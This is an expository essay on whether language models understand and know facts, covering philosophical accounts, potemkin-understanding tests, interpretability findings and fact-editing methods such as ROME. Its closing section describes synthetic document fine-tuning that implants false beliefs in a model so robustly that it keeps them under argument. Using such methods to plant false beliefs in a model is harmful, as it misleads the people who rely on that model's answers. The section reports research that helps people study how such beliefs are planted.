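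The same kind of experiment also shows why "knowledge" is a slightly odd name for what Davies defined. Researchers edited one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and it then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. The edited model could meet all three of Davies's conditions for a rule that puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, but it wouldn't know that the tower is there, because the tower is in Paris. His conditions describe how information guides behaviour, and knowledge of a fact would at least require that the information also be true.

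Gareth Evans gave another reason for doubting that tacit states are beliefs. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can use the belief to stay healthy, warn a friend, or murder an enemy, whereas a speaker's tacit grasp of grammar helps only to produce and understand sentences. Budding mentions this difference and leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense. Language models seem to have a similarly limited grasp of grammar, but they may be able to use facts about places more widely, since information about the Eiffel Tower's location can affect both a quiz answer and a walking route.

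### What a user can infer

If a model has instrumental knowledge of common medicines, it reliably answers ordinary questions about them. A user can then reasonably trust it on the usual adult dose of a well-known painkiller, as she would trust a calculator with a sum. Her confidence should depend on how well the model has done on questions like hers. A good record on adult doses is weaker evidence about a rare drug or a child with kidney disease, and the definition doesn't specify where the reliable range ends.

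If the model has tacit knowledge of the dose, she can also expect the same answer when she rewords the question. But five matching answers aren't five pieces of evidence, because the same internal cause may produce all of them, and if it is wrong, they will all be wrong. On the library view, she has a different reason for some trust, because the answer probably derives from what people have written about the drug. She still wouldn't know who those people were or whether they were pharmacists.

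When a pharmacist says she knows a dose is safe, her customer normally assumes that she has grounds for saying so, that she would have heard if the official advice had changed last month, and that she would tell him if she weren't sure. He may also assume that she understands why the dose is safe and could work out what to do if he were taking something else. None of the thinner notions of knowledge supports these assumptions. A particular model might still justify some of them, for example because it looks up current advice or gives well-calibrated estimates of its uncertainty, but a user would need separate evidence of that.

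## Whether understanding lies in performance or in internal structure

A customer who wonders whether his pharmacist understands why a dose is safe can ask her whether it would still be safe if he weighed less, drank alcohol or took a second medicine. If she answered all such questions correctly, it would be odd to insist that she might not understand. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose understanding it would be reasonable to doubt even if it answered just as well.

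Block's machine carries on typed conversations of a limited length, say an hour. Its programmers have written out in advance every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. Its replies would be as good as its programmers' own, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

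Nobody could build Blockhead. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block didn't think this mattered, because a merely possible machine is enough to refute the claim that intelligence is just good behaviour. But size matters when we judge a real system, because a language model's weights can't hold Blockhead's table. A model that handles a wide range of new questions must therefore be using a more compact method, so its answers could be strong evidence of understanding even if understanding doesn't consist in giving them.

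### Two ways to predict a fall

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between having evidence of understanding and having understanding with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of measurements and returns the matching entry. EQUATION calculates the distance from a formula,

d = ½gt²

where t is the time in seconds and g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, this gives 19.6 metres. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance.

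Two scientists could agree on all this and still disagree about which system has the deeper understanding of falling objects. One picks LOOK-UP because it scores higher. The other picks EQUATION because it includes how distance depends on time, which LOOK-UP's list leaves out.

The second scientist holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal representations or procedures. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do. Ludwig Wittgenstein anticipated the ability-based account, since he thought that someone understands a word if she can use it properly, whatever is in her head.

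Someone who holds an ability-based account doesn't have to prefer LOOK-UP. If LOOK-UP's list covers only whole seconds, it has no entry for how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. EQUATION can therefore do better than LOOK-UP on a test that includes new cases, and this can be seen without examining their internal structure.

Both accounts have difficulties. A model-based account needs a criterion for which internal properties matter, and researchers need a reliable way to find them. Those properties also have to guide behavior. If scientists found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of someone who constantly misapplied it, most people would hesitate to say that she understood it. An ability-based account requires inferring a general ability from a finite set of answers. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, its ability might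 cover all falling objects or only those in a vacuum. The easiest way to predict how it will do with a feather falling through air is to read the formula, which is evidence about its structure. High scores can also mislead once developers train systems to do well on a particular test.

Proponents of either account can also require the system to have conscious experience or the right causal history. The causal requirement leads back to the dispute over grounding.

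### Whether understanding requires experience

A mother might tell her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, even though the girl knows what the word means. Chen and colleagues take this example from the philosopher Stephen Turner. It suggests that people can understand some things only if they have felt them. Grief is another plausible case. A friend who has never lost anyone may say all the right things and still not understand what a widow is going through.

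Some philosophers extend the requirement to science. A student may know that the sun is about 1,300,000 times the size of the earth, but understand it far better when her teacher puts a peppercorn next to a bowling ball. If this better understanding is the ability to picture the difference, and picturing is a conscious experience, then a system without consciousness can't gain it.

The example shows that experience can help, but not that it is necessary. Some people who report that they can't form mental images at all can still learn astronomy. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether someone understands. Many people are sure they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it.

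Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Even if nobody can build an accurate internal model of love without having been in love, the understanding would be the model, so a system that acquired the same model another way would understand love too. Anyone who thinks understanding love includes knowing what it feels like will reject this.

The requirement that understanding involve conscious experience is most plausible for other people's feelings and least plausible for tides or arithmetic. It can't explain the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, since presumably neither feels anything. It would also make the question about language models much harder to answer, because there is no accepted way to measure consciousness. Anyone who applies it to every subject should therefore be unsure whether models understand anything, unless they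 are already sure that models have no experiences.

### What a person who understands can do

Alison Hills gave a useful list of the abilities involved in her 2016 paper "Understanding Why". Suppose that q is the reason why p. On her account, someone who understands why p has the right beliefs about p and q, and in suitable circumstances can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain it in her own words;
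3. infer p from q;
4. infer a similar conclusion p′ from a similar reason q′;
5. give q as the explanation when told that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

A student who has memorised a textbook page on tides can manage the fifth item and imitate the second fairly well, but the fourth is harder. If the moon were twice as far away, its effect on the tides would be an eighth of what it is now, because the effect falls with the cube of the distance. The sun's effect is now a little under half the moon's, so the sun would become the main cause. A student who understands tides could infer that the tides would be smaller and that the times of high water would mostly follow the sun.

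On ordinary textbook subjects, current chatbots can follow an explanation, give one in different words, and reason from cause to effect or from effect to cause. Whether they can do the same for similar but unfamiliar cases depends on the subject and the question. They can also fail on slight changes to familiar questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal weighs more than a kilogram of feathers. These cases are the most informative, because the standard explanation may appear thousands of times in a model's training data and the variation not at all.

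Hills doesn't specify in the list how many failures are too many. People who understand tides also make mistakes about them, especially when tired or in a hurry. A model that explained something perfectly and then failed to apply it in simple cases would be more worrying, because that combination is rare in people.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested for this combination in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A short exam can show that a person understands a concept, they argue, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one question about the definition will expose the mistake.

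To state this precisely, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each piece of text it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Call the correct interpretation f\*. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions such that, for any interpretation f that a human might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

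So any person who gets the keystone right understands the concept. This may not be true of a language model, which might misunderstand in ways no human does. If the model gets everything in S right but f ≠ f\*, it has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, the researchers asked the model to judge whether examples fit the concept, produce its own example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that broke the scheme, and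 then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

The average potemkin rate was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. Guessing would give the right answer half the time on the classifying task, so the researchers doubled its error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27 per cent of the questions wrong. For the other two tasks, the rate is the proportion of wrong answers. The models varied a good deal. When producing examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23 per cent of the time and Qwen2-VL 62 per cent.

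One objection is that a definition is too easy a keystone. A teacher wouldn't credit a pupil with understanding the quadratic formula just because he could recite it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications before counting a model as having passed the keystone, but performance on further questions was only modestly better. Another objection is that the tasks were so hard that people would fail them too. Their reply to this is weaker. They gave examples of mistakes that they thought no human who understood the concept would make, but giving people the same tests would have provided better evidence.

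Their claim that no human would show this pattern is also too strong for some of the literary concepts. Someone who had learned English entirely from books could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then rhyme "cough" with "though". She would understand what a rhyme scheme is but misjudge how some words sound. A model that learned mainly from text might be in a similar position. This explanation doesn't apply to the game theory concepts, which don't depend on sound.

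The researchers also tested whether the models misunderstood concepts consistently or had conflicting ideas of them. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an instance of that concept. Some models were seriously incoherent and others only slightly. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means it contradicted itself about a third of the time. o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, scored 0.03, and the average was 0.22.

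In a further test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, then marked their own answers. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered correctly that they were third cousins, but rejected this answer when marking it. The average rate of disagreement was 31 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also wrongly approve its own mistakes. A disagreement shows that the model made at least one mistake, but the mistake might be a slip, just as a student who marked her own exam a week later would probably disagree with some of her answers.

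These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that models often state correct principles without reliably applying them. Zhang attributes this to their architecture, which he thinks separates the pathways for instruction and action. If he is right, the gap should persist in newer models with the same basic design. If it shrinks as they improve, training is a better explanation than architecture.

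### Problems whose answers nobody stored

A more direct way to rule out retrieval is to give models problems whose answers aren't in their training data. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish crystallized understanding of a principle, which a model acquires in training and reuses, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem. They looked for the fluid kind in ARC-AGI, a test made of small coloured grids. The solver studies a few pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example that blue squares fall until they hit a red one.

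Beckmann and Queloz reported that these problems were typically hard for language models. Scores on the original version of the test have risen greatly since then, and a newer version requires the solver to explore unfamiliar environments.

High scores on puzzles like these are hard to explain as retrieval of stored answers. But they are weaker evidence that a model can discover principles in general, because developers know what kind of puzzle the test uses and can train models on similar ones.

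Mathematics is a better test in one respect, because someone can check each step of a proof as well as the answer. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The organisers choose problems that contestants shouldn't have seen before. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Gemini's proofs. Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI marked its model's proofs, which is a less independent check.

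A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, wrote its solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, after people had translated the problems for it. Such a check almost rules out plausible but invalid steps, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A developer's announcement of a mathematical result is much weaker evidence if the result has been neither formally checked nor independently reviewed.

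A model that writes a valid proof of several pages for a new problem isn't looking it up. It may well be combining techniques from its training data, but human contestants also combine techniques they learned from years of practising on old problems. These results count heavily against the idea that models are like Blockhead. They don't show what the models are doing instead, and a model could be excellent at Olympiad problems but poor at applying its own definition of a haiku.

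### Concepts, facts and principles inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz look for understanding in a network's internal structure. They take understanding to be the grasp of connections, and distinguish three levels according to whether a network connects different appearances of the same thing, different things in the world, or many facts under one principle.

Their main example of the first level is a feature, meaning a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to something in the input. Templeton and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a very large list. One item corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active when text named the bridge or described it without naming it, including in other languages, and when the input was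 a photograph of the bridge. It reached its highest values only for that bridge.

The researchers then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude would ordinarily have said it didn't have one, but now it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature does affect what the model writes. Some doubt remains about the method, since a sparse autoencoder can produce features that are artefacts or that don't match the ones the model uses, but an artefact would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

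At the second level, the network links features to one another. After the attention mechanism has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together, the small network in the same layer can activate the feature for the bridge, and its weights can then activate features for facts about it. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, the result might be 0.9 times the direction for San Francisco, plus 1.0 times the direction for "completed in 1937", plus 0.8 times the direction for "designed by Joseph Strauss". The model can then use any of these to answer a question.

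Beckmann and Queloz call this "state-of-the-world understanding", which seems too generous a term for recalling a single fact. A student who has memorised that the moon causes the tides has also linked two things, but people usually contrast such memorisation with understanding. The word "understanding" fits the third level better.

The clearest example is the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, where the numbers wrap round. Their clock had 113 numbers, so 55 plus 71 was 13. The network learned to add by turning numbers into angles. The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock face with twelve numbers, each 30 degrees from the next.

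On this clock, 9 becomes an angle of 270 degrees and 5 an angle of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network has no protractor, but it can represent each angle by its cosine and sine and combine them with two standard formulas:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

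The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270 degrees, and about −0.87 and 0.5 for 150 degrees. The formulas combine these to give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which are the values for 60 degrees. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could produce the wrong number. The network solves this by doing the same sum on several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. If each step on a second circle is 150 degrees instead of 30, the scores are as follows:

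| Possible answer | 30-degree circle | 150-degree circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The second circle cancels the high scores of 1 and 3, and the right answer is now well ahead. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles.

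The network had first memorised its examples and begun to get new sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". To find out what happened during the delay, Nanda and colleagues disabled the circuit at various points in training to see how well the network did from memory alone, and then disabled everything except the circuit. They found that the circuit had formed gradually before the jump. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers. It lost them because training penalised large weights, and the circuit could produce the same answers with smaller ones.

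This looks much like a change from LOOK-UP to EQUATION. On a model-based account, the trained network has a good claim to understand clock addition, because a single procedure connects all the sums and produces the answers to ones it has never processed. It would still fail much of Hills's list, because it can't follow or give an explanation. A chatbot that explains clock arithmetic well but gets the sums wrong would have the opposite problem. People usually have both abilities, while the network and the chatbot each have only one.

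### Othello, Manhattan and the planets

Clock arithmetic has one simple rule. A harder question is whether a network that learns to predict sequences also learns about the situation that produces them. The best-known evidence that it can comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. One move can change the colour of many discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show what is on the board.

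In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from the training data. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello has far too many possible positions for the model to have memorised them all. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. At first only fairly complicated probes could do this, but Nanda and colleagues found that simple ones worked too if they were trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When the researchers altered the activations to change a disc, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

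Li compared the model to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two people call out their Othello moves. After many games, the crow starts calling out legal moves of its own. The players look outside and find that it has laid out seeds in a grid that matches their board. When they move the seeds, it calls out a move that fits the new arrangement. It would be hard to argue that the crow was only repeating sounds.

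The study of street directions by Vafa and his colleagues is a reason not to generalise from this. Their model gave accurate routes through Manhattan, although the map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. This false map made the model worse at finding detours than a taxi driver with an accurate mental map would be. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

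Vafa's team applied similar tests to Othello. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, for example, a model that keeps track of the board should treat the same moves as legal after both. A model trained on random games did well on these tests, but one trained on championship games did badly, although it nearly always produced legal moves. Random games include many strange positions that good players avoid, which probably made it harder for the model to do well without keeping track of the board.

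In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formula they found was nothing like this, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

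The result makes sense given the model's task. A planet's next position follows quite smoothly from its last few, so representing a force would have helped little. In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravitation, which Newton published more than fifty years after Kepler's death. Newton's theory went deeper because it explained Kepler's laws and also covered other phenomena, such as falling apples and tides.

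These studies also tested for different things. Li and Nanda looked for a representation of the board and checked that it affected the next move. Vafa's team used a stricter test, asking whether everything a model did was consistent with a single map or law. A model could fail that test even if it represented most of the board most of the time and used that representation to choose its moves. There is some evidence that Othello-GPT is like this. It seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules work almost as well.

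### Sound mechanisms and shortcuts in the same model

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which amount to understanding and some of which are memorised answers or crude shortcuts. Several mechanisms often operate on the same question at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the total at around 92, another calculated that it should end in 95, and a third calculated that the last digit should be 5. Together they produced the right answer, 95.

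Shortcuts usually survive training because a large model has room for many ways of answering the same question, and training adjusts its weights to make the right next token more likely. If a rough rule helps with common cases and a better method handles the rest, the model can keep both. In the clock network, the penalty on large weights eventually removed the memorised answers, but that network had only one kind of problem to solve. A chatbot's training covers almost everything people write about, including many facts, such as telephone numbers, that can only be memorised.

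A model may therefore have a sound mechanism for reasoning that other mechanisms override. Researchers have found a circuit in some models that tracks the logical form of an argument, and other mechanisms that respond to whether its content is plausible. "All apples are edible fruits" and "All edible fruits are fruits" imply that all apples are fruits. The argument from "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions" to "Some apples are institutions" is equally valid, as long as there are any apples. Models are less likely to accept the second argument because the mechanisms that respond to content override the logical circuit.

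People make the same mistake. Psychologists have known for decades that we judge valid arguments more harshly when we find their conclusions hard to believe. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too, but think that we can override them and that we look for simple principles to cover many cases, whereas a model's mechanisms have little central control. A physicist at work may do this, but it is less obvious that most people do so most of the time. A model that writes out its reasoning and checks it before answering may also have some of the control that they think is missing.

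Asking simply whether a model understands is therefore usually a mistake. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying the system and the subject, for example whether GPT-4 with access to a calculator understands addition. Even this may not be specific enough if a model uses a sound method for some sums and a shortcut for others. One could reasonably say that such a model understands addition to the extent that the sound method determines its answers, much as we say that a student partly understands something. By this standard, the planetary model would not understand gravitation at all.

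Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated some of these mechanisms by distinguishing weights that matter to a model's performance on many different inputs from weights that matter on only a few. When they removed the second kind, the model became much worse at reciting passages from its training data and at answering factual questions without a source. It mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text included in its input.

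## Whether facts stored in the weights amount to knowledge

Merullo's experiment suggests that a model's factual answers depend partly on different weights from its reasoning. Researchers can also edit a single fact in a trained model so that it answers, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Such experiments are some of the best evidence on whether a model knows facts or only tends to complete certain sentences in certain ways. A person who started to believe that the tower was in Rome would also change her mind about what language its guides speak and how to get there from Berlin. If the edit changed only how the model completed one sentence, there would be little reason to say that its beliefs had changed.

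### From a name to a fact

Each layer of a transformer applies attention and then a feed-forward network. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that these feed-forward networks work as memories that pair keys with values. Each unit in the first half of the network responds to some pattern in the text, such as a mention of a television show. When it responds, the second half adds a matching list of numbers, the value, which makes some next words more likely. Many units respond to any given text and their values add up, so a fact need not be stored in a single unit.

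In 2023 Geva and others traced how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". At the last token of the company's name, the early feed-forward networks add information about many of the company's attributes, much more than the sentence requires. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the end of the sentence. In later layers, attention copies the attribute that fits this relation to the same position, which makes "Apple" the most likely next word.

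Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where this recall happens. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same sentence through the model three times, for example "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation while the model predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
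3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one of the recorded activations back, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward networks and little from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

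### Moving the Eiffel Tower

If a feed-forward network works as a memory, researchers should be able to write a new fact into it. Meng and colleagues did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treated the second half of one such network as a table of numbers, W, that turns a key k into a value Wk.

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first finds the key k\* that the network produces at the end of the words "Eiffel Tower", averaged over 50 short random openings. It then searches for a value v\* that would make "Rome" the likely answer while leaving the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" much as it was. Finally, it replaces W with a new table Ŵ:

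Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the researchers want and the one the network now gives. C summarises how the network's keys usually vary, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the change along directions that many other keys share. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives the simplest kind of table, called "rank one".

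Applying the new table to k\* gives Wk\* + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. The division in Λ cancels the factor (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, leaving Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the value changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. In a toy case where C⁻¹ makes no difference and the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) isn't affected, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6 of the change. An edit can therefore also change the values for subjects with similar keys. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for subjects to have dissimilar keys.

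After such an edit, GPT-J answered a question about getting to the Eiffel Tower from Berlin as if the tower were in Rome, and suggested Roman sights nearby. Across 2,000 edits, the new answer became more likely than the old one 99.9 per cent of the time for the edited sentence and 99.1 per cent of the time for rewordings. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was the more likely of the two 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent before editing. When the researchers instead trained the model on the new sentence, the correct answer for those subjects was more likely only 10.3 per cent of the time.

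Meng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing a fact and saying it. On their view, someone who knows a fact can use it in other wordings and contexts, and can learn it without changing her mind about unrelated things. These requirements sensibly exclude a model that has only learned to repeat a sentence. But like Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, they aren't enough for knowledge, because a model can meet them for a falsehood. Fierro and colleagues also notice that researchers usually credit a model with a fact if it completes one sentence correctly, but hold edits to a stricter test that includes rewordings. By that test, a model may have known fewer facts before it was edited than researchers credited it with.

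### Where the fact was

The success of these edits suggests that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate how much information about it each layer carried, then edited the fact at various layers. If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

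The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1 per cent. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

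This is probably because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. A ROME edit could therefore change the model's answer wherever the original fact is stored, while leaving much of the old information in place. The edit also changes the weights in an unusually regular way, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how to use the rank-one form of the change to find the edited layer.

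The result means that an edited answer is weak evidence about how the original fact was stored. It doesn't count for or against knowledge, because a person can know the capital of France even though nobody can point to the part of her brain that contains it.

### Ripple effects

If Lionel Messi moves to a club in Miami, he probably also plays in a different league and lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They built a test from 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 randomly chosen ones and 1,000 about well-known subjects, with six kinds of follow-up question. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

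| Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Who are Carminowe's siblings? | They now include Prince |
| What do Prince's siblings do? | The answer now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | They now include Carminowe |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | They now include Carminowe |
| Who are Prince's other siblings? | They still include Tyka Nelson |
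| Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The scores cover only edits that had worked on the fact itself, and follow-up questions about facts the model had got right beforehand. Even so, three editing methods, including ROME, averaged between 38 and 66 per cent. They nearly always handled questions that used another name for the subject, but did much worse on questions that required an inference. For GPT-J edited with ROME, the score on simple logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for well-known ones, which have more facts connected to them.

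The researchers examined 200 of ROME's failures with GPT-2 and found that the model had kept its old answer in only 27 per cent. In the rest, it produced a new wrong answer, unrelated text, or an answer such as "unknown". The edit had usually disturbed the related facts without correcting them.

The same models often made the inferences correctly when the prompt began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. With LLaMA, this kind of prompt beat ROME by 29 points on average. So the low scores show that changes to the weights often didn't carry over to inferences about siblings, not that the models couldn't make such inferences.

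These models date from 2019 to 2023, and the larger ones handled the problem better. Researchers were still trying to solve it in 2026, in papers such as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

### Facts that come out only one way

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits.

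Ordinary training can have the same result, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. They trained models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a piece called "Abyssal Melodies". Models that had learned such statements with the name first could complete them in that order, but when asked who composed the piece, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

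The models could easily reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, so the failure came from what training had stored. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from its training documents, and found that adding these consequences to the training text made the model better at reversals.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that a model can store a fact without being able to use it. They invented 100,000 people and trained small models on biographies that gave each person's birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on only one biography per person, always in the same words, could recite the biographies but failed most of the test questions. Models trained on several biographies of each person, with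 the sentences reworded and reordered, answered nearly all the questions correctly.

Probing the models' activations suggested a reason. When a model had been trained on a single biography of each person, its activations contained the person's employer only after it had processed the sentences that came before the employer. With varied biographies, the information was already available at the person's name. The model trained on single biographies is like someone who can recall a date in the third verse of a song only by singing from the beginning. She has memorized the words, but it would be generous to say that she knows the date.

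Thousands of people have written that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, in many languages and with the words in every order. The birthplace of a minor official may appear on only one web page, and a model that can recite that page may still fail a simple question about him. This is the clearest case of a fact that is in the weights without the model knowing it in any useful sense, and it is a reason to distinguish among a model's facts.

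### Facts implanted with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared direct editing with synthetic document fine-tuning, which is much closer to how models normally learn. A language model writes fake news stories, textbooks and academic papers that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers train another model on them. They used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages so that the trained model wouldn't keep bringing the claim up.

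The researchers implanted each of 24 false claims separately in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer had turned down a place on a rival tour. Others were absurd to anyone with a basic education, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F.

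One test checked whether models used an implanted claim when nobody had mentioned it, for example when writing software for an oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. Models trained on documents containing the claim usually did, except with the most absurd claims. Models given only a persuasive prompt did too. AlphaEdit, a newer method of direct editing, did poorly, often conveying only one consequence of the claim.

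The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break each claim's several paragraphs of background into single sentences for it. The documents also spelled out some of the claim's implications, so the models may have learned those directly rather than inferring them. That is less likely for the bakery's maintenance costs, which are several steps away from the temperature of a cake.

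The prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure. Those trained on documents mostly kept it when another model argued against them over four turns, and even when the researchers told them they had just been trained on something false. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one test, Qwen3, a smaller model trained to reason before answering, noted that 350°F was the usual advice and still settled on 450°F.

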